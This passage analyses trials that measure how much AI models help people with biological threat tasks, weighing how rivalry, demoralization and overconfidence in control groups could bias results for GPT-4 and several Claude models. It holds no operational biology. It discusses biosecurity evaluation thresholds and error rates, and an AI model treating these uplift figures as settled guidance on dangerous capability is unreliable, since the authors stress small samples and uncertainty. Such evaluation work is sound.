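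The finding that AI helped holds despite participants' misplaced confidence. Both groups were overconfident, but the AI group was less so. On answers that participants were completely sure of, those with AI averaged about 45% and those without about 35%. On several tests, the AI models scored much higher alone than the people using them did. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49% and their users 25%. Greater trust in the models would probably have increased the measured uplift on those tests. Awareness effects might therefore change the size of the measured benefit from AI, but are unlikely to reverse it.

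### Trials with experts

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Some people in each group had access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

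If rivalry raised the expert controls' accuracy by one point in this trial, the gain from GPT-4 would have been 1.88 points without rivalry, instead of 0.88. Temporary enthusiasm in the AI group could just as easily have produced most of the 0.88. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its results apply to a model from 2023.

In the virology exercise with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the more recent trials, knowing who had AI could affect two results in different ways. The first is the comparison with the six controls. On the full 96-point rubric, people with Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the points and controls about 37%. Demoralization could explain this gap if three of the six controls gave up and handed in work worth about 10%, while the other three scored as well as the AI group. That is possible in such a small group, but it would be obvious from the hours they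 worked and the sections they left unfinished.

Anthropic had linked the other result to a benchmark. It would have considered the model's performance notable if people using it averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18, but they averaged 4.3. Rivalry and demoralization among the controls can't affect that figure, because it depends only on the AI group.

Without misplaced confidence, the biologists' average with the model could have been below 1.8 errors instead of 4.3, but only if that confidence caused more than 2.5 of the errors. The model averaged 4.0 errors in five runs on its own, so the biologists' knowledge doesn't seem to have removed many. They may have trusted the model too much to check its work, or they may have checked and not found the mistakes. A record of which steps they checked would help to distinguish these explanations. If they couldn't find the mistakes, 4.3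 is a fair measure of what such people can do with the model.

Differences in trial conditions may matter as much as knowing who has AI. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days instead of three.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an earlier round of the crop-protection exercise, which gives every team AI. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease and three did not. Two of the non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in knowledge. Rivalry and demoralization over access can't explain the result, since all the teams had the model. But if the ranking had been random, non-specialist teams would have taken the top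 two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead.

In the same exercise, expert graders also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Each two-person team worked for 16 hours with it, or four working days of labour in total. Nobody did the work without AI, so the time saved was not measured. Outside experts' forecasts in METR's first trial with developers were off by a factor of about two, but even the graders' lowest estimate would have to be ten times too high for the AI to have saved no labour.

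Misplaced confidence is especially likely to affect ratings by people who have used a model. More than a dozen experts probed Mythos Preview for dangerous help and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have taken top ratings from at least a third of them as a sign that the model had reached its higher threshold. None gave the top rating, and the median was 2. Several experts felt that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may also be worst at recognizing errors outside their own field. If misplaced confidence inflated the ratings, the real uplift was even lower, so this bias can't reverse the conclusion that the model fell short of the threshold.

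The bias could matter more when ratings are close to a threshold. MCNAIR notes that the assessment of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts in some exercises, and only three for chemical weapons. With three raters, one person's enthusiasm or distrust can change the median.

### Where evidence from novices may not apply to experts

Rivalry could affect a trial with experts more than it affected Hong and colleagues' main result, where the low success rate limited its effect. A novice who can't do the task without AI gains little by trying harder to compete. An expert who already earns a third of the points without AI could gain or lose many more, depending on how she reacts to her assignment.

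Misplaced confidence may also harm experts' performance more than novices', because experts would catch more of the errors if they checked. In its red teaming of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. But expertise in a neighbouring field may not be enough to catch such errors. In a small 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, biologists with graduate training assessed an unfamiliar biological risk. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because the model's fabrications misled them, though the difference could be due to chance.

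Comparing novices with AI to experts without it can't fill this gap. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the tests. The experts' scores also came from a separate exercise, so they can't show how experts would react to being the control group in an AI trial.

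The novice trials include months of laboratory work, whereas the expert trials have mostly asked for written plans. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in the lab. Failed experiments there could correct misplaced confidence and show discouraged participants in the control group that they were falling behind.
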